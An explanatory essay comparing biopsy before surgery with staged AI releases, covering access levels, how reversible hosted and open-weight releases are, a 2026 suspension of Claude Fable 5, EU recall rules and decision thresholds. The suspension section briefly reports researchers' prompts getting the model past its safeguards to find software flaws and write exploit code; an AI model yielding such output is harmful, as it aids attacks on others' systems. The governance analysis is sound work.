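# Biopsy before surgery as a model for the staged release of AI systems

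## Biopsy before surgery and staged release of AI

A biopsy is the removal of a piece of tissue so that a specialist can examine it for disease. Doctors often take one before an operation because they cannot reverse the operation, and the sample may show that the patient needs a different one or none. In a staged release, an AI developer gives a new system to a few users, or releases it in a limited form, before deciding whether to release it more widely. Both practices use a small step to inform the decision about a larger one. However, a developer may not be able to follow the doctor's rule of testing before taking the larger step, and may not always need to, because it can withdraw some releases. The two practices have separate literatures, so any parallel between them is an argument to check rather than a finding from either field.

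### From a patch of skin to a decision

Skin biopsy is the clearest example. When a doctor cannot tell by eye what an abnormal patch of skin is, the usual next step is a punch biopsy, which removes a small full-thickness cylinder of skin. Zuber, in *Punch Biopsy of the Skin*, describes a circular blade that the doctor rotates down through the skin and into the fat beneath, freeing a core 3 to 4 mm across. A single stitch closes the hole. The patient is awake, and a patient handout of the same title (2002) mentions only a local anaesthetic. A pathologist, a doctor who identifies diseases from cells and tissue, then examines the core under a microscope, and the treating doctor uses the pathologist's report to choose the treatment.

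If the pathologist finds something harmless, and that fits how the patch looked, the patient usually needs no operation. Sometimes the result is unclear, and the doctor may have to repeat the biopsy. *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* attributes some unclear results to a poor choice of technique. If the pathologist finds cancer, a surgeon normally cuts it out, and the report helps determine how much healthy skin to remove with it.

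Daruish and Stefanato (2026), in *Surgical Management of Cutaneous Neoplasms*, describe how risk affects surgery for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. For a low-risk tumour, the surgeon removes 2 to 4 mm of normal-looking skin around it. For a high-risk one, the surgeon removes 5 to 10 mm or uses a slower method that checks the whole cut edge under the microscope. Some high-risk features, such as size and a blurred border, are visible from outside. Others, such as an aggressive growth pattern or cancer cells around a nerve, show up only in the tissue. Daruish and Stefanato summarise the sequence as "Biopsy First, Plan Surgery Second". Surgeons face this decision often, as they put new non-melanoma skin cancers in the UK at about 156,000 a year.

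### Why the rule makes sense

The rule is sensible because four things are usually true of a skin biopsy.

1. The sample is cheap and nearly harmless. Daruish and Stefanato rate the punch as the easiest technique and the one with the least morbidity. Some numbers exist for a neighbouring procedure, punch excision, in which the doctor uses the same kind of blade to cut out unwanted tissue completely. *Efficacy and Safety of Punch Excision Combined With Adjuvant Therapies* cites a series of 1,294 patients in which 0.9% had bleeding afterwards and 0.2% an infection. Those figures carry over to biopsies only roughly, but they suggest small harms.

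2. The sample resembles the whole. A core a few millimetres wide is useful only if the rest of the patch is like it, or if the doctor knows where the worst part lies. For a large growth, Daruish and Stefanato advise taking the core from the thickest part.

3. The result arrives before the disease advances much. A report that took a year would be worthless for a tumour that spreads in months. This condition is stricter for some patients than for others, since rapid growth is itself one of the signs of a high-risk squamous cell carcinoma, another common skin cancer.

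4. The result can change the plan. If the surgeon would remove the same piece of skin whatever the pathologist found, the biopsy would be a wound for nothing.

The same conditions apply beyond skin biopsies to any probe, meaning a limited test or release used to decide whether to take the larger step. They are also fairly independent of each other. For example, a sample can be safe, quick and decisive, and still come from the wrong spot.

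### Melanoma, where the whole lesion comes out first

Even in dermatology, taking a small sample first is not a universal rule. The best-known exception is suspected melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells. Guideline Central's *Clinical information to be provided to the pathologist* (2018, updated 2022), a set of melanoma recommendations, lists narrow excisional biopsy as the preferred technique, in which the doctor removes the whole visible lesion with a margin of 1 to 3 mm to make the diagnosis. If the pathologist confirms an invasive melanoma, the surgeon then performs a wide excision, a larger operation that takes a margin of healthy tissue. Daruish and Stefanato give that margin as 1 to 2 cm, measured around the scar of the first procedure.

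The reason is mostly the second condition. Treatment of a melanoma depends heavily on its greatest depth, and a partial biopsy, which takes only part of the suspicious area, can miss the deepest point or miss the cancer altogether. Misdiagnosis is markedly more common after a punch biopsy of part of a melanoma than after removal of the whole. Doubt about whether the sample resembles the whole also makes the fourth condition harder to meet. According to *Biopsies for skin cancer detection* (2018), a review for family doctors, when a biopsy of part of a suspicious lesion is benign, the doctor must still remove the rest and send it to the pathologist. The benign result is then of little benefit to the patient because it doesn't change the plan.

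Doctors apply the exception flexibly, though. Under the same guideline, they may sample only part of the lesion when it is very large, when it is on the face, hands or feet, or when they have only a low suspicion of melanoma. Removing the whole lesion is harder on the patient in the first two cases and less likely to be worthwhile in the third.

An excisional biopsy may also be the only operation a patient needs. HealthDay's *Diagnostic excisional biopsies with clear margins sufficient for melanoma in situ* (2025) describes a study by Clio Dessinioti and colleagues of 401 patients whose melanomas had not yet grown beyond the top layer of the skin. Every lesion had an excisional biopsy first, and a wide excision followed for 92.3%. The researchers concluded that the biopsy may be enough when the edges of the removed tissue are clear of cancer, in which case it would serve as both test and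 treatment. The result is tentative because the study relied on old records and only around thirty lesions had gone without the second operation.

So melanoma surgeons still work in stages, with a narrow excision before a wide one, but they make the first excision large enough to answer the diagnostic question.

### What a developer releases

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers make a system by combining a model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.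 GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

Much of what follows depends on where the model's weights are kept. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and people send it requests and receive answers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Some authors count these as separate levels of access, but in both the weights never leave the provider. The provider can therefore monitor requests, limit their rate, check who users are and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adopts.

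When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model. Such models are often called "open source", somewhat loosely, because many developers keep back the training data and code. By publishing the weights, the provider gives up most of its means of control, and nobody can recall copies that others have already made. However, not everyone can use the model immediately, because the hardware can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, takes at least $200,000 worth of processors.

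Companies also use their own models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the developing organisation, where it does real work. They note that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permissions no customer gets, such as writing to the company's experimental code or launching training runs. Outsiders also see very little of this use. Internal deployment therefore differs from a punch biopsy, which is small in every respect that matters to the patient, because it involves few users but can be very large in other respects. The difference matters because *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced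 systems will first be used internally.

### The usual stages

A cautious developer tends to use a system internally first, then give access to outside testers, who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and then to selected partners, who use it for real work. Next, the developer opens hosted access to anyone who signs up. It publishes the weights last, if at all. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for example, announces a preview for a small group of trusted partners, after outside testing and before a planned wider release. Many developers never publish the weights of their strongest models, while others publish early or skip steps.

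An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested a different sequence, starting with research papers and the general design of the model, then opening an API, and releasing the weights last. Developers also don't always control the pace of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and intended to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

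Releasing a system slowly also has drawbacks. Solaiman describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argues that the more open levels make outside audits and research easier but make risks harder to control. A developer that stays near the closed end keeps control, but it excludes many people who might have found faults and concentrates power in its own hands.

### Two meanings of staged release

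The term "staged release" has changed meaning, which matters for the comparison with biopsy. It became familiar in 2019, when OpenAI published successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. Today the term mostly means widening access to a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as releasing models to "progressively larger groups". A recent example of a narrow first group is the selected companies that received the model Claude Mythos Preview under Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

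In the older sense of staged release, the developer studies a smaller model to judge a larger one, much as a doctor might remove a small mole to learn about a larger one on the same arm. This is informative if the two are alike, but the larger model may have abilities that the smaller one lacks. In the newer sense, the model tested can be the one that everybody will get, so there is less doubt about whether it is representative. There is more doubt about the early users, who are few and hand-picked and may never try what the public will try in the first week. Even the model may not be quite the same for everyone, because the developer may change the safeguards between one group and the next. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two such versions of a single underlying model, one for vetted organisations and one for general use.

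The two senses also differ in what the developer can take back. Each step of the GPT-2 release made another set of weights permanently public, whereas a developer that hosts a preview keeps the weights and can end access to the model.

Biopsy and staged release also differ in which result leads to the larger step. A doctor operates after a bad result, whereas a developer widens access after a clean one. If a biopsy report is wrongly clean, the doctor leaves a tumour in place, which is dangerous, though the patient may come back when the patch grows. A developer who receives a wrongly clean result gives more people access to a system with an undetected problem. How bad that is depends a good deal on whether the developer can narrow access again.

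## Working out what can be undone

Undoing a release can mean three things: stopping further use of the system, getting back every copy held outside the company, or repairing effects that have already occurred, such as a computer break-in that the model helped with. A developer may fully achieve the first and make no progress on the third, so calling a release "reversible" is misleading without saying which meaning is intended.

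A surgeon can stop an operation partway through, but once it is over, the removed skin cannot be put back. The surgeon can still repair the wound by closing it or covering a large gap with skin from elsewhere, and the patient usually heals with a scar. An unnecessary excision harms one patient once, whereas a flawed AI system can keep causing new harm for as long as people use it.

The table applies the three meanings to surgery and to four ways of using or sharing a model. In one of these, fine-tuning access, a customer sends examples to the provider, which trains an adjusted version of its model on them and hosts the result.

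| | Stop further use | Get copies back | Repair past effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Only before the operation ends | No copies exist, and removed tissue stays out | Partly, with a scar |
| Internal use | Yes, the company controls both the computers and the users | Nothing to retrieve unless someone took the weights | Partly, if the company kept backups of what the model changed |
| Hosted access | Yes, often within hours | The weights never left, but users keep the answers | Case by case, and mostly by other people |
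| Fine-tuning access | Yes, if the provider disables the adjusted versions too | The provider normally keeps the adjusted weights, while customers keep their examples and answers | As for hosted access |
| Open weights | Partly, by making copies harder to find or run | No | Case by case, while new effects keep arriving |

The entries for hosted and fine-tuning access need some qualification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can use fine-tuning to override a hosted model's safeguards. The provider can still disable the fine-tuned versions, but it must either identify the dangerous ones or disable them all. Both entries also assume that the weights stay with the provider. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before its planned open release. Leaked copies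 of a hosted model are as hard to recall as copies of an open one.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European data-protection guidelines, classes weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, even when the developer shares them privately with a known partner. A contract can require the partner to delete its copy, but the developer mostly has to rely on the partner's word that it has done so.

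A provider that hosts a model has milder options than shutting it down. It can block users, limit their requests, remove features or rule out certain uses, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Shutdown, the bluntest option, was tried very publicly in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, for defensive computer security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control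 powers. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government's stated reason was national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get past the safeguards with unusual prompts. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws attackers could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

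Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the order gave no details of the concern, and that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

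The company then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown did very little to stop an attacker from doing what the Amazon researchers had done, because the attacker could have used another model.

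However, Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. An official might also be concerned with more than the comparison covered, because a harmless bypass may still be a sign that others exist. Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, eventually, though its testers had spent thousands of hours without finding one. Commentators were similarly divided over the order. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, who called it "cartoonish", and the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as a weapon.

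Anthropic restored access in steps. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users around the world had the model again on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

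The case is good evidence that a provider can switch off a hosted model quickly and at very large scale. Kahn reported at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived, that the models were disabled. But Anthropic could not cut off only the people the order named, so everyone else lost the model too. A provider may also be unwilling to switch a model off. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

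It is not evidence that anyone reversed what had happened between 9 and 12 June. Users still knew on the 13th whatever they had learned from the model in those three days. There may have been little to repair, since Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. If so, the case is a poor test of repair.

### What outlasts a shutdown

Software flaws are the most obvious thing left behind. A vulnerability is a defect in somebody else's program, and it stays there when the model that found it goes offline. To remove it, the program's owner has to write a fix and customers have to install it. If an attacker has already used the flaw, they also have to find out what the attacker took or changed. Good uses also have lasting effects. A flaw that a defender fixed with Fable's help on 10 June was still fixed after the shutdown.

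OpenAI (2024) described a similar, earlier case in a submission to a US government consultation. It had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models. It argued, plausibly, that it could not have done this if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the model on their own machines. Closing an account stops further requests, but the hacker keeps the answers already received.

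Keeping records of how a model was used helps somewhat with repair. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly so that it could study jailbreaks. With records like these, a provider that discovers a dangerous technique can look for others who used it, and may be able to warn the people they targeted. This makes it possible to repair some harm that would otherwise go unnoticed, although the victims still have to do most of the repair themselves.

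A rival's model can also outlast the one it learned from. In distillation, a developer sends another model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones, without needing the original weights. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. OpenAI has since retired that model, but the examples are still online for anyone to train on. The original provider cannot shut down a model trained this way, and neither can anyone else if its developer publishes the weights.

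How much a rival gains this way depends on the number and kind of answers it can collect. A provider can forbid the practice in its terms, limit the number of requests and look for accounts that behave like data collectors. A three-day release gives a rival less time than a year-long one, though automated accounts can collect a lot in three days. The provider may not find out until the rival's model appears, and by then the provider can protect only its next model.

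The knowledge that a capability exists also remains after a model is withdrawn. Once people have seen a model do something, rivals know that the research is worth funding and attackers know what to ask for. This probably matters less than the other lasting effects, because it saves people some searching but they still have to do the work themselves. It also doesn't depend much on release. Anthropic had told the public that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, so well before Fable 5 went on sale, anybody who read the news knew roughly what such a model could do.

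Users' dependence is a different kind of problem because it makes the shutdown itself harmful. Companies build products on hosted models, and people reorganise their work around them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that shutting down or altering a model conflicts with the stability that users want, particularly in research, where scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, conclude that developers need to be able to remove features or entire models quickly and to limit the harm of doing so.

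Fable 5 was a mild case in this respect because it had been out for only three days and Anthropic's customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. If the order had come a year later, many more of them would have had products that relied on the model. So a hosted release tends to become harder to reverse with time, even though the developer can still switch the model off as easily as on the first day.

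### A faulty file that was gone in 78 minutes

A faulty update to ordinary software can be quick to stop and slow to repair, as happened with CrowdStrike, which sells a security program that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small configuration file meant to help the program spot new kinds of attack. An error in the file made Windows crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company reverted the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it, and machines that first connected after that time were unaffected.

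Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices by the time CrowdStrike withdrew the file, or about 109,000 for each minute that it was available. Many of these machines crashed every time they started, before they could fetch the corrected file, so somebody had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete, but it came ten days after the company had withdrawn the file.

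CrowdStrike released the file because an automated check had a bug and the company trusted that check after four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. It already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but not quick updates like this one. Afterwards it promised to send them to a small group of machines first.

A chatbot that only writes text cannot directly crash a customer's computer. An AI agent, which takes actions such as editing files or running programs, can come much closer to doing so. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the provider can stop it within minutes, but the customer will still need a backup to recover them.

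### How quickly harm adds up

A small calculation shows what a switch is worth. Suppose that a flaw in a hosted model causes 100 harmful events a day, that the provider takes three days to notice, and that it then needs four hours to shut the model off. The total is the daily rate multiplied by the time the model stays on:

100 × (3 + 4/24) ≈ 317 events.

The numbers are invented, but the delays are similar to those in the Fable case, where the order came three days after the release and the shutdown came a few hours later. Of the 317 events, 300 happen before anyone notices the problem. An instant switch would prevent only about 17, while noticing a day sooner would prevent 100. Once a provider can shut a model down within hours, it should probably put more effort into monitoring than into a faster switch if it wants its releases to be reversible.

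The rate matters as well. CrowdStrike noticed and reacted far faster than the imaginary provider, but still had millions of cases because the file reached so many machines at once. The calculation also leaves out how bad each event is and whether anyone can repair it. The provider can apologise for 317 rude answers, but 317 break-ins would each need a separate repair, mostly on computers it does not control.

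With published weights, the total has no such end point. At 100 events a day, it passes 317 on the fourth day and reaches 36,500 after a year. In reality the rate would change. It might fall as people move to newer models or potential victims improve their defences, or rise if someone builds an easy tool to exploit the flaw. If the developer persuaded the main websites to remove the model and this halved the rate to 50 a day, that would help, but another 317 events would still follow within a week.

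### What is left to do about published weights

Nobody can take back the copies of published weights, but their use can still be limited to some extent. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained both points in 2024. A developer can have its model taken off Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing method with no central point of control.

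NTIA observes that people are more likely to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to stop has more effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that removing a model from the main websites is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. Delisting is therefore most effective against people with little skill or money, and least effective against a well-equipped group that saved a copy in the first week, which may well be the group that most worries the developer.

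Open weights also make the model itself harder to repair. A provider that hosts a model can correct a fault once for every user. A developer of open weights can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it, and a person who wants the fault has good reason to keep the old one. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can also strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Researchers are developing hidden marks in the weights that would show which model an altered copy came from. These marks may help to establish what went wrong, but a determined person can remove them, and they do not stop anyone from running the model.

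Because so little works after release, Tse and colleagues focus mostly on what can be done before it. They favour filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information along with a request. If a published model later turns out to be too dangerous, they advise shifting attention to the websites, businesses and potential victims around it. One example OpenAI gave of such work is better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder to misuse a model for biological weapons. This work can reduce future harm without changing the model, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer does not control it.

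### Withdrawal and recall under EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers who already have it, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is, roughly, a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than private purposes. The amended version of *Article 3* leaves both definitions unchanged.

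The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, the broad kind of model behind products like ChatGPT. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls this the most extreme measure open to the office. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph also warns that the office has too few staff for the job.

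A provider can recall a hosted model by disabling access to it. For published weights, each part of the definition of recall is hard to apply. Returning a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy. Each person who runs the model decides whether to take it out of service, and the developer cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer. The developer can switch off its own hosted version, ask websites to remove the files, and tell the business users it knows about to stop using the model. It might also change the licence, but licences are weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models ended up in Chinese military use even though the licence prohibited it.

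The definition of recall leaves several points unclear. It requires only a measure "aiming to achieve" the result, so a developer could arguably comply while thousands of copies keep running. It covers systems held by deployers, which, read literally, excludes a hobbyist who runs the model at home. It also defines the recall of an AI *system*, whereas Article 93 refers to recalling a *model*. A court or the Commission may settle these points, but no ruling can make a recall of weights work as well as a recall of cars, where the manufacturer can at least count the vehicles that come back.

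Neither withdrawal nor recall covers repairing harm already done. Even if a provider carried out both perfectly, people the system had already harmed would have to seek compensation under other laws.

The *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly avoids the problem by including safeguards that apply before a model's weights are published. Companies that sign it promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but its examples of safeguards also include staged access, such as keeping the weights unpublished at first. Under the Code, companies should protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them.

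### Withheld models can still come out later

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. A developer that is unsure therefore has reason to try more reversible forms of access first, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests experimenting with partial access before a full open release. OpenAI gave the same reason for offering GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, since it could adjust access if harmful uses emerged.

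The Chinese company Z.AI followed this order with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, since it comes from a framework that Z.AI co-wrote with Tse and colleagues. The case does show that a developer can hold weights back for a while and still publish them later.

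However, waiting also causes losses that can't be undone. A developer can still release a model later, but the people who would have used it in the meantime don't get that time back. Hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside provider may need a model they can run themselves, and defenders may want to find their software's flaws before attackers do. The advantage of waiting also shrinks if a competitor publishes something similar. A surgeon faces much the same choice, because an operation can usually wait a week, but the tumour keeps growing. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer or surgeon can learn during it.

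## Deciding whether a small test is worth making

In 1980 the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for deciding when to test a patient, when to treat at once and when to do neither. A developer can use the same method to decide whether to release a model now, test it first or withhold it. The best choice depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release.

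### Two thresholds

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two cut-off points for a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient has a disease. The doctor should test, and act on the result, only if the estimate falls between them. Below the lower cut-off, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to justify treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease too likely to leave untreated. The range between the cut-offs shrinks from both ends if the test is expensive or risky.

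de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give some real ranges for tuberculosis. They report a South African study in which clinicians decided what to do about invented patients with HIV. The researchers used those decisions to work out when a rapid genetic test was worth doing. For a stable hospital patient who might have the disease, the range ran from a chance of 8.2% up to 97%. For an unstable patient it ran from 0.08% to 23%. Clinicians skip the test and treat the unstable patient much sooner because a missed infection is more dangerous.

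The estimates are the weak point. Researchers weighed the harms of tuberculosis against those of its treatment and calculated that a doctor should treat without further testing once the chance of disease reaches about 2% to 3%. Most physicians put that threshold at 20% to 50%. One explanation, from de Rooij and colleagues, is that doctors feel worse about harming a healthy patient than about failing to treat a sick one. AI developers have far less data to work from than doctors have on tuberculosis, and they profit from a release, so their estimates may well be worse.

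### The same method for a release

For a release, the danger is a harmful model rather than a disease, and withholding the model takes the place of treatment. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the model would cause severe harm after release
- B, the benefit of releasing a safe model
- L, the loss from releasing a harmful one
- s, the probe's sensitivity, or the share of harmful models that it flags
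- t, its specificity, or the share of safe models that it clears
- c, the cost of the probe, including any delay

Assume that withholding pays zero and that a harmful release brings no benefit. On average, immediate release is then worth

(1 − p)B − pL.

If the developer probes first and releases only after a clean result, it gains B when the model is safe and passes. It loses L when the model is harmful and the probe misses the problem, and it pays c either way. Probing is therefore worth

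(1 − p)tB − p(1 − s)L − c.

Probing is better than immediate release when the loss it prevents, psL, is greater than its cost plus the benefit lost by flagging safe models, (1 − p)(1 − t)B. Solving for p gives the lower threshold:

p > ((1 − t)B + c) / (sL + (1 − t)B).

Probing is better than withholding when its value is above zero, which gives the upper threshold:

p < (tB − c) / (tB + (1 − s)L).

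These are the medical formulas with different letters. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025), B corresponds to the harm of treating a healthy patient and L to the benefit of treating a sick patient.

Suppose B is 100, L is 1,000, and the probe costs 5, flags 80% of harmful models and clears 90% of safe ones. The developer should release without a probe if the chance of harm is below the lower threshold of 15/810 (about 1.9%), withhold without a probe if it is above the upper threshold of 85/290 (about 29%), and probe in between. The probe is most useful when the chance of harm is about 9%, where a developer without one would be indifferent between releasing and withholding.

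Now suppose that the probe flags only 10% of harmful models. The lower threshold rises to 13.6% and the upper one falls to 8.6%. No chance of harm can be both above 13.6% and below 8.6%, so the probe is never worth making. Because the probe also flags 10% of safe models, its result tells the developer nothing about whether a model is harmful. With the other numbers unchanged, the sensitivity has to exceed about 15% before the probe is worth making. A probe could fall short of even this low sensitivity if, for example, its users never try what attackers will try.

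The formulas understate the value of probes in one respect. They assume that the developer never releases a flagged model, but in practice the developer can investigate the problem, fix it and test again. A false alarm then causes a delay rather than the loss of the whole benefit, so probing is worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

### A release can be its own test

A harmful release causes a smaller loss if the developer can withdraw the model quickly and withdrawal stops most of the damage. Reducing L from 1,000 to 100 moves the range for probing from 1.9–29% to about 17–77%. The table gives the average value of each choice. Withholding is always worth zero.

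| Chance of harm | Release now (L = 1,000) | Probe first (L = 1,000) | Release now (L = 100) | Probe first (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 82.1 | 98 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 45 | 70.5 | 90 | 79.5 |
| 20% | −120 | 27 | 60 | 63 |
| 40% | −340 | −31 | 20 | 41 |

At a 5% chance of harm, the developer should probe if L is 1,000 and release immediately if L is 100. When L is 1,000, the probe prevents an average loss of 40. When L is 100, it prevents an average loss of only 4, but still costs 5 and loses 9.5 in benefits from safe models that it flags by mistake. Even a perfect probe would only break even with immediate release when L is 100, because it would prevent an average loss of 5 and cost 5.

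If a developer can easily withdraw a release, the release serves as its own test. Real use shows whether the model is harmful, and the developer's losses are limited if it is. Surgery cannot serve as its own test in this way because the surgeon cannot put the skin back.

The result depends on L being 100, which requires that somebody notices the harm early, that the developer is willing and able to act, and that little of the damage outlasts the shutdown. If the worst outcome is a single disaster that happens before anyone notices, withdrawing the model hardly reduces L, even for a hosted model. For published weights, L stays close to 1,000, so a probe is worth making even when the chance of harm is only a few per cent.

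### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. Development that looks profitable on average may still be a mistake, because it removes the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the extra value of having that chance "option value". In the same year Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible options too often.

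The release example shows how valuable it can be to know whether a model is harmful before releasing it. With p at 5% and L at 1,000, immediate release is worth 45 on average, so a developer that considered only the average would go ahead. If it could instead wait, find out for certain whether the model is harmful, and release it only if it is safe, the average would be 95 before subtracting any benefit lost to the delay. The developer should be willing to lose just over half of the model's benefit for that information. If L is only 100, immediate release is worth 90, and the developer should give up no more than about 5% of the benefit.

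Waiting is only worthwhile if the developer learns something, so it matters whether information arrives by itself or only when people use the model. Economists who study AI have made opposite assumptions about this.

### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that information arrives with time. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some industries would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. It is therefore best to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others gradually, speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely.

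Their example suggests a very slow schedule. They assume a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, that any danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and that half the industries using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, adoption takes almost 60 years, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because its long-run benefits are so large that a delay reduces them relatively little. Under their updating rule, even 20 years without any sign of danger would lower the 20% chance only to about 8%.

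These schedules are for a whole economy, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. A developer whose model would show its faults within weeks could learn far faster. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument about incentives applies more directly to a single release. They find that firms adopt the technology too quickly because each firm ignores some of the harm to other people.

The threshold method can go wrong in the same way. A developer that would bear only 100 of a loss of 1,000 would use L = 100 in its calculation and release without a probe at a 5% risk. It would reach the same decision as a developer that could withdraw its model cheaply, but only because others would bear the remaining 900. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology according to the harm that firms ignore. If a regulator cannot set a separate tax for each industry, it can still help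 by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

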